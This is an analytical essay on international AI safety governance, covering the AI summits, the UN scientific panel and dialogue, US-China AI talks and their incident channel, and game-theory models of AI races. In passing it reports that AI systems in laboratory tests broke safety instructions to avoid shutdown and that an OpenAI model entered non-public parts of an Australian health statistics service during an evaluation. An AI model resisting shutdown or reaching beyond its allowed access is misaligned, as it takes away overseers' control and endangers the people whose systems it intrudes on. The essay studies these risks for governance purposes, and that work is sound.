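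India's technology minister said that the country had secured over $250 billion in infrastructure investment commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration signed by US, Russia, China*. The Trump administration attacked global governance at the summit but could still sign the declaration, because it was voluntary and, as Vikaspedia notes, stressed respect for national sovereignty.

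### Did wider membership cost safety?

The later summits included more countries and paid less attention to catastrophic risk, but the signatures don't suggest that developing countries made this change a condition of joining. Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the Seoul statement, which included passages on biological weapons and AI that evades oversight. Most developing countries were absent from the first two summits because the hosts had kept the meetings small. When the Paris summit played down severe risks, Britain gave the neglect of security as one reason for not signing.

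There was still a good case for a wider agenda. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Some of the dangers these countries face were also easy to miss at Bletchley. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Better language support would therefore make AI safer for a hospital in northern Ethiopia to use, as well as more accessible.

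The clearest loss was a common set of thresholds, which governments still lacked when they went to Paris. In July 2026 the UN panel found that developers were still defining their own, with no standard evaluation or outside verification. If two labs built equally dangerous models, one could therefore release its model and the other withhold it without either breaking its own policy.

Wider membership probably wasn't the main reason for this failure. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his administration was unlikely to accept common thresholds at a meeting of any size. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi did make the subject easier to drop by not prioritizing the work left unfinished in Seoul.

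### From consensus to a vote at the UN

In 2024 the United States and China still supported each other's AI resolutions at the UN. The General Assembly adopted the American resolution, which China co-sponsored, without a vote in March. Mishra (2024) reports in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that it called on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law, and to help developing countries share in the benefits of AI.

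The Chinese resolution followed on 1 July, with over 140 sponsors and American support, according to Daily Sabah's *UN adopts China-proposed resolution on closing gap in AI access* (2024). It mainly aimed to help poorer countries build AI capacity. The draft in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) encourages rich countries to transfer technology, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so no American company would have to hand anything over. It also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment". On the day the resolution was adopted, China's ambassador showed what he meant by this when he criticised planned American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

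Neither resolution is binding, and each country could read its own policy into them. Still, less than three years ago, Washington and Beijing were able to agree through them on general language about both safety and access.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives both bodies narrow jobs that exclude military AI. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can have the same nationality. They summarise existing research each year and may not tell governments what to do. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs then write a summary.

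The United States chose to let this resolution pass without a vote, though it was willing to object to others. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the secretary-general's list of panel members came before the Assembly. The United States demanded a vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it objected to the Russian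 expert's links to state institutions.

America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to the Inquirer. Two American and two Chinese scientists still sit on the panel. The vote did not stop the panel's work, but the United States, the government with the most influence over frontier labs, now formally opposes the panel.

### What the panel found

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took up their posts, and plans a full report in 2027. Its most important finding for an international regime is that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results companies choose to share. The panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", and contrasts this with the independent testing of medicines and aircraft.

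The report also says that there is not yet a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm (United Nations, 2026).

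The panel adds less new evidence than its official status suggests. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and the panel cites that report for its finding on developer goodwill. The two reports agree partly because one relies on the other. But the panel's mandate from the General Assembly and its members from countries such as Burkina Faso, Iran, Pakistan and Russia make it harder for a government to dismiss these concerns as a Western preoccupation.

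### The first Global Dialogue

Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

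The organisers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that safety has lost ground in official meetings because governments have other priorities, not because companies, researchers and campaigners have lost interest.

Secretary-General António Guterres asked for progress on safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD. The co-chairs' summary, as described in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, finds agreement on four other points:

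- AI could do a great deal for development if countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Closing the gaps in computing power, data and skills needs sustained investment.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these mentions a red line or a limit on frontier models. No government has committed to them either, because the summary records what the co-chairs heard and is not a negotiated text.

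The second session, in New York in May 2027, could go further. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. The Dialogue currently has no mandate beyond that session, but the Assembly may then decide whether to continue both it and the panel. Experts at a Brookings meeting in July doubted that the UN would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models.

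### A shared report and shared tests

The *International AI Safety Report* was first promised at the Bletchley summit. An interim version was ready for Seoul, the first full edition came out just before Paris, and the second came out just before New Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. That edition's advisory panel has a Chinese nominee but no American one, although the United States supported the first edition.

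The network of national AI safety institutes has the opposite gap, because it connects rich countries with at least one poorer one but does not connect the United States with China. It grew out of the leaders' agreement in Seoul, and the American government announced plans for a first meeting in San Francisco later that year, according to KEI's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name and called it a network for AI measurement, evaluation and science.

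The members have run several joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first in late 2024, on Meta's Llama 3.1. A second tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and a third, in 2025, tested whether AI agents would leak private data or help with fraud and cyberattacks.

The main purpose was to learn how to test consistently. Small differences in set-up or translation can change a model's score, and this would be a serious problem for any treaty based on test results. If a rule barred labs from releasing a model that scored above 60% on a test of dangerous skills, and the institute in London measured 55% while the one in Singapore measured 65%, the lab would prefer London's result. The institutes need to solve this problem before governments can rely on each other's tests.

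China is also recruiting partners for testing work. At a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July 2026, a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing methods and resources, Brookings reports. If the two efforts exchanged methods, the American and Chinese governments could compare results without joining the same network. Otherwise, each side could end up with tests the other doesn't trust.

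### Do shared facts lead to binding rules?

None of these efforts binds a frontier lab. A company that abandoned its Seoul pledge would face bad publicity but no penalty. The UN panel counts over 40 types of governance instrument and finds that they rarely measure whether anything has improved. It warns that without such measurement, governance may become merely symbolic.

Defenders reply that governments need shared facts and the habit of working together before they can agree on rules. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, campaigners and academics, reports this argument from an event connected with the Dialogue. The event's moderator said that norms, standards and meetings could provide direction "while regulation follows".

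History partly supports the defenders. The first ozone treaty, in 1985, required research and cooperation but no cuts in harmful chemicals. Governments agreed on binding cuts just two years later. Climate change is a less encouraging example. The UN's climate scientists published their first assessment in 1990, and global emissions were still rising more than 30 years later.

Governments may not have that much time with AI. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. It also warns that by the time policymakers have clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act. This weakens the case for establishing the facts first, especially for sudden dangers such as loss of control. The warning matters less for fraud or bad medical translation, where evidence builds up while governments can still respond.

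The best evidence for the defenders comes from California. Safety frameworks, which the Seoul pledge encouraged, have spread, and twelve companies published or updated theirs in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. California then made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers through a law, SB 53, that also requires them to report serious incidents. Brookings notes that the reporting rules draw partly on the *International AI Safety Report*. A voluntary practice and a shared body of evidence thus helped produce a binding law within two years of the Seoul summit. But California could pass that law because it has power over the companies, many of which are based there. Legislators in Nairobi have far less power over labs in San Francisco or Beijing, even though they can read the same report.

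## What have Washington and Beijing agreed with each other?

Nearly all frontier labs are in the United States or China, so those two governments could regulate them without waiting for the rest of the world. In public they have agreed on very little, and none of it is in a treaty. In 2024 they said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they promised talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The Trump administration says they have also reached an understanding on other military decisions, but China has not confirmed it.

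### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The Americans came from the National Security Council and the State Department. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

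Washington saw the talks as a specialised channel for managing security risks, while Beijing saw them as part of a wider effort to steady the relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Afterwards, American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round.

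The only concrete result came from the leaders themselves. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise covers only the final decision, so AI could still sift warning data or recommend a strike. It also required little change from either side, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to decide.

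Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of this period modest. Asia Society says the Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office.

### How the talks restarted

The new administration showed little interest in reviving the channel until Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that officials quietly discussed an emergency channel just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. At that summit, their first meeting of the year, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

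Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York on 20 September. They met at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase and also discussed trade, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, 央视新闻 reports.

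Responsibility for the AI talks had therefore moved from security officials and diplomats to the people who negotiate tariffs. It helps that Bessent and He are more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, and that their teams were already on their eighth round of trade talks and used to meeting. But neither of them runs a testing institute or an army, and a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the talks on AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by the Washington Examiner, had expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, but the governments haven't published even those.

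### Two versions of the September agreement

The two governments reached some agreement on AI when Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, although both had been dismissive when the heads of several American AI companies called for stricter regulation in the weeks before. Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media called them "fearmongering" to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

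Washington and Beijing did not publish a joint text. The American account of the agreement is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese account is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
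| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreement to set one up for "SI incidents" | Agreement to set one up for "AI incidents" |
| Term for the technology | Both leaders chose "super intelligence" | No mention of a choice |

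The texts match closely enough that officials must have negotiated them together. They differ mainly over the name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's text uses "AI" throughout. This is harmless while both terms mean the same thing. But if the legal definition Trump has ordered turns out to be narrower than what China means by AI, the two governments would have different ideas of what the channel covers, which could cause trouble.

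Both texts list AI's risks and benefits as subjects for the dialogue. China can use the discussion of benefits to raise its complaints about access to American technology. During the summit, Xi said that the two countries should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) also points to China's interest in the benefits. Brookings lists chip controls, Chinese access to American models, open models and who attends among the questions that the governments still have to settle.

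The Chinese text also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It does not link the memorandum to the AI channel, although a serious AI incident could easily be mistaken for a military one.

### What would happen after an alert?

Some people have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent has since said that either government should be able to quickly report a serious incident involving its own models. But by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China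 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

These details would matter if an American AI model entered a Chinese hospital network. A similar incident occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

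OpenAI would first have to notice the break-in and tell the US government. An American official would have to decide whether a break-in with no known damage was "serious", and find the right person in Beijing. Meanwhile, Chinese security staff might have spotted an intruder coming from an American company's computers. They could reasonably take a late alert for an excuse. Even if the alert arrived early, they would have to decide whether to believe it and whether they could ask for the model's activity logs.

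In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that one side could misread a technical fault as an attack, because the United States and China have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

Open models raise another problem. If criminals in a third country use a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American bank, it is unclear whether Beijing should treat the attack as an incident involving "its" model. The Chinese developer may know nothing about it, so the warning might have to come from the victim's government. A channel in which each government reported only on its own country's models would miss such cases.

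Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. For example, the governments could exchange a few invented cases and compare which ones each would report. They would learn a lot about each other's reporting thresholds without disclosing a real failure.

### What happened in Shenzhen

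On 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The week before, Bessent told a dinner in New York that "super intelligence" would be a main subject of consultations there, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, The Straits Times reports. The mood in Shenzhen was warm, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. Washington had tightened its chip rules days earlier.

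The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

Bessent's wording leaves its scope uncertain, however. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and later of launching a "major military operation". If a general ordered an attack using drones that choose their own targets, the attack would satisfy the last version, because a human launched the operation. It would probably break the first, because no human took part in choosing the targets.

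China's account does not settle the matter. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The article presents this as Xi's view, not as something the leaders agreed. Neither it nor Xinhua's longer Chinese account mentions military decisions. In the longer account, Trump proposes cooperation on "super intelligence" while Xi still says "artificial intelligence", so China seems willing to quote the American term without adopting it.

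Only Washington has described the understanding on military AI, so for now it is best treated as an American account of a conversation. In Lima, by contrast, both governments put the nuclear promise in writing. China's silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong, because official accounts often leave things out, and the leaders may well have discussed military AI and left the details vague. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

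It is also doubtful that the AI exchange promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a session since.

Officials could say that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counted as the exchange, since both September texts used the vague word "exchange" and Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. But China's accounts of Shenzhen mention neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. They say only that the two sides will draw up an action plan for stable relations, which might include AI.

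### What the scientists proposed

Scientists from the two countries have been more specific than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought senior Chinese and Western researchers together since October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. They speak for themselves, so they can discuss limits that officials would hesitate to mention, but they cannot commit anyone to those limits.

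In Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, they proposed five red lines. An AI system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, seek undue power, substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. It also should not mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

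In Venice that September, they called on states to prepare together for AI emergencies, developers to show that their models were safe, and funders to pay for independent research into verification. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked for red lines that outsiders could check.

Washington and Beijing could use the red lines to decide what to report through the incident channel, because a model that crossed one would clearly warrant an alert. The red lines would still need refining. For example, China's safety framework says that AI has begun to improve itself, so officials would have to decide how much human approval of self-improvement is enough.

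The Venice proposal on safe models also resembles an idea from the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who suggests in a Caixin article that the official talks next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has said he wants to exchange testing methods, so there is some overlap with the American agenda, but neither government has adopted the scientists' list.

### Symbolism or a first step?

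People who see the record as symbolic have plenty of evidence. Two and a half years after Geneva, the governments have made one shared promise about nuclear weapons and planned a channel that nobody is known to have used. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the summit left unresolved. In the same interview where he praised the military understanding, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American labs had to stay ahead of them.

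Crisis channels between the two countries also have a poor record. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone with authority in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America expected limited results from the talks but told Reuters that a channel for sharing observations about AI incidents would be an important starting point, ThePrint reports. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said that both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. Wang Zichen, who works at a Beijing think tank, said in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the relationship's stability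 depend less on the two leaders.

The Cold War gives their view some support. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, when they trusted each other little, because slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Only in 1971 did they define which nuclear accidents to report, promising to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and start a war. So governments can set up a channel before they agree on definitions, although with AI they may not have eight years to agree on them.

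The AI channel compares less well in other respects. The 1963 agreement specified the cable route and a backup radio link, and the line was working ten weeks later. Ten weeks after Xi left Washington, neither government has publicly named an office to receive AI alerts. The sceptics are right about what exists today, but the two governments could still make the channel useful with little effort. They could name contacts and hold a practice call without slowing AI development or settling their dispute over chips.

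Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade may take up most of their time, because they extended their tariff truce by only two months in September and have yet to finalise tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country.

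## Do the differences make agreement on safety harder?

Governments can differ over AI in their aims, in their beliefs about how dangerous it is, and in how much they trust each other to keep a promise. Different beliefs about the danger can make it impossible to agree on a limit, but different aims are a fairly small obstacle and can even help. People who say that the United States and China are too far apart for an agreement often mean all three differences at once.

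### Two states and a limit

Suppose two states must each decide whether to limit their most advanced AI or race ahead, without knowing what the other will do. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what each result is worth to one of the states.

| | The other state limits | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state limits | 4 | 1 |
| This state races | 3 | 2 |

Each state does best if both limit AI, because neither then has to fear a disaster or the other's lead. The worst result for a state is to be the only one that limits AI, since it falls behind and could still suffer from the other's accidents.

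A state should limit if it is sure the other will, because it gets 4 instead of 3, and race if it is sure the other will race, because it gets 2 instead of 1. Usually it won't be sure. If p is the probability that the other state limits, limiting is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average, or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Limiting is better when p is above 1/2. Two states that have the same aims, agree about the danger and would both prefer the shared limit will still race and get 2 if each puts the chance that the other limits at 40%, only because they don't trust each other enough.

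Now suppose one state mainly wants AI in its factories and clinics, so being alone at the frontier is worth only 2 to it. Racing then gives it 2 whatever the other state does, so it should limit when p is above 1/3, including at 40%. If the other state understands this, it will limit too and both will get 4, so the difference in aims has made agreement easier.

This works only if the difference is real and the other side believes it is. China wants to compete at the frontier as well as equip its factories, so an American official could reasonably doubt that China would gain so little from being alone at the frontier.

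Different beliefs about the danger of AI are a bigger problem. Suppose one state sees little risk in advanced AI, so it values racing alone at 5 and racing against the other state at 3. Racing is now better for it whatever the other state does, so more trust would not change its choice. If the other state knows this, it will race as well, which means one sceptical government is enough to prevent a limit that depends on trust.

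Milder scepticism also matters. If racing alone were worth 3.5 to a state and everything else stayed as in the table, the state would have to be two-thirds sure that the other would limit before it did so itself. If racing alone were worth 4, it would have no reason to limit even if it were certain that the other would.

Still, the sceptical state would rather have both sides limit (4) than both race (3). It might accept a limit if it knew that the other side would catch it if it cheated and would then start racing again, so verification could partly make up for a lack of trust.

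### Would governments see it this way?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a pause that the rival doesn't match is always a loss. The formula leaves out the harm from an AI disaster, on the grounds that domination by a rival is the more immediate threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes the dangers that a race creates for both sides and arrives at the order of preferences in the table. The two papers disagree about what governments fear, which game theory can't determine.

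*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is based on a game in which the unsafe choice earns more points in every round. Over the whole game, two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each, and two who never do can expect 68 each if they avoid disaster. Two unsafe players therefore do better on average than two safe ones until the chance of losing everything passes about 13%. If one government put the risk of disaster at 5% and another put it at 20%, they would want different things from a treaty even if they agreed about everything else.

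In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe would have to be before each state preferred to pause. Both states pause out of self-interest if they both think it would be bad enough, and both race if neither does. There are two cases in between. In one, like the example above, each state will pause if it trusts the other to. In the other, the leading state pauses but the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

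Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, but they concede that a moratorium has little chance at present. They argue that its chances are improving because people take the danger more seriously than they used to. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which reveal little about what Trump and Xi believe.

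Fear of a catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But Trump resists guardrails because he fears losing America's lead, and Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as governable. Neither government acts as if it thinks a race would probably end in disaster.

### What the example leaves out

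The two-state example treats each country as one person making a single choice. But companies build the models, government departments disagree, and governments can change course every few months. A limit can also be loose or strict, and a third country might catch up or download an open model.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, models a race in which teams gain speed by giving up safety. Any number of teams can compete, and the one with the highest score for skill minus safety wins. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

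Suppose there are two teams, and differences in skill can be as large as the advantage from abandoning safety. At full enmity, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if no team knows any team's skill, including its own, and 67% if every team's skill is known to all. Halving the enmity cuts these figures to zero and 42%. Adding a third team at full enmity, with all skill levels known, raises the risk from 67% to 75%.

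Enmity depends partly on the rivals' aims, so the model supports the idea that rivals can be more careful when they don't both need to win. It doesn't cover differences in belief, because every team in it agrees about how dangerous it is to neglect safety.

The finding about information weakens the case for Washington and Beijing telling each other about their unreleased models, because a leader that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. But Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). They model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Both firms face a risk of disaster when either one's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the firms can hide their progress for a while, each has more to gain from secretly speeding up, which makes mutual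 restraint harder to sustain.

The difference is that Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. If one firm speeds up, the other can too, and fear of this can keep both slow. The second model is probably closer to relations between the United States and China, which watch each other's releases and will be making choices for years. But the first model points to a risk in disclosure without restraint. If Washington learned that a Chinese lab was two weeks behind instead of seven months, an American lab might well shorten its tests.

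Fudenberg and Koh also find that the risk of disaster has to be high before restraint is the only stable result. At low risk, the firms race. At moderate risk, they might do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Suppose that racing together would make both firms' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than holding back together. In the simplest version of the model, holding back is better for them only if the yearly chance of disaster is above roughly 10%. That threshold is high because the firms in the model care only about their own profits. A government that also counted the harm to its citizens should hold back at a much lower risk.

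In their model, restraint requires the most from the leading firm, which stops at some point and waits while the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. They think their results might apply to the United States and China. If so, Washington would have to let China catch up, which is what the Trump administration least wants to do.

AI labs can also move too fast for reasons unrelated to a foreign rival. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effects of impatience and harm to others from the effects of competition. An American lab could be impatient for profit and careless about people outside the company even if China had no AI industry.

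Some kinds of cooperation need less trust than an agreement to limit AI development. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models make strategic choices, compares capability races to a prisoner's dilemma but standard-setting to coordination games. Suppose China and the United States want different formats for reporting AI accidents, but both would rather share either format than have two. Once they have chosen one, neither gains by secretly using the other format. They may argue for months about which to choose, but they can settle that by bargaining.

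### What American and Chinese documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for agreement in what the two countries tell their own people. The researchers collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed, then rated the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

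On risks, they found strong overlap on unreliable systems and on users' lack of information about AI. Overlap was moderate on most other risks, including bias, poor cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak only on privacy. They found less agreement on policy. Both sides wanted to consult widely and to use AI to improve safety. The two sides differed more over licensing, outside audits and testing, and most over matters such as legal liability, disclosure, and controls on data and compute.

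The two countries therefore agree more on the risks than on how to address them. Their weak overlap on compute controls is a particular problem for a capability limit based on compute.

Even when the two countries agree that something is dangerous, they may assess it differently. Both countries' documents mentioned chemical hazards. In American policy, the question was whether AI would make it easier to build a weapon than it already was with the internet. A Chinese state think tank tested models for hazardous chemical content under "content security", the same category as gambling and pornography. A model that refused to discuss poisons but could design one when the request was disguised might pass a content security test but fail a test of whether it makes weapons easier to build.

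The researchers acknowledge most of the study's limits. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how consistently they had sorted the passages. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive-branch documents, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese evidence is also out of date. The study found only some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or escapes control, but China's 2026 safety framework discusses both at length. The two governments may therefore now be closer on catastrophic risk than the study suggests, and further apart on regulation.

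### What rivals can study together

Working together on a subject can be unsafe even when countries agree about it. A shared fear of AI hacking, for example, could make each side keep its methods secret. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint work in four areas of research might make AI more powerful in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage.

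| Area | Example | A risk of working with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a lab used for training | The rival plants a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Each state pushes for rules that suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety research | The rival uses them to build more capable models |
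| Evaluations | Testing how well a model can hack | Ways of getting the best out of a model in a test also make it more useful |

They judge verification and protocols the most suitable. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can be designed to confirm a claim without revealing much else. If both sides help build the tools, they are more likely to trust the results. Sabotage is still possible, so the authors suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

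Washington and Beijing could use these results in their talks. The incident channel still has no agreed definition of an incident, and writing one is among the safer kinds of cooperation. Treasury Secretary Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods is riskier, at least for tests of hacking or weapons skills. The two sides could start with less sensitive tests, such as how often a model states falsehoods.

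The ratings are the authors' own judgements and do not account for the benefits of cooperation, so a project rated low-risk could also have little value. But rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and each country was safer if the other's weapons were harder to set off without permission. If someone invents a reliable way to stop an AI system from copying itself, it might be as easy to share.

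Researchers already have the contacts for such work. From 2017 until at least 2022, Americans who wrote about AI safety had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers had no foreign authors.

### The case that the differences block a regime

The United States and China have each built a forum that the other has not joined, which is probably more a sign of distrust than a cause of it. Washington also opposes the UN's scientific panel. That leaves no obvious place to negotiate a worldwide limit, but two governments that wanted a deal could make one without any of these bodies, as Washington and Moscow did with their hotline.

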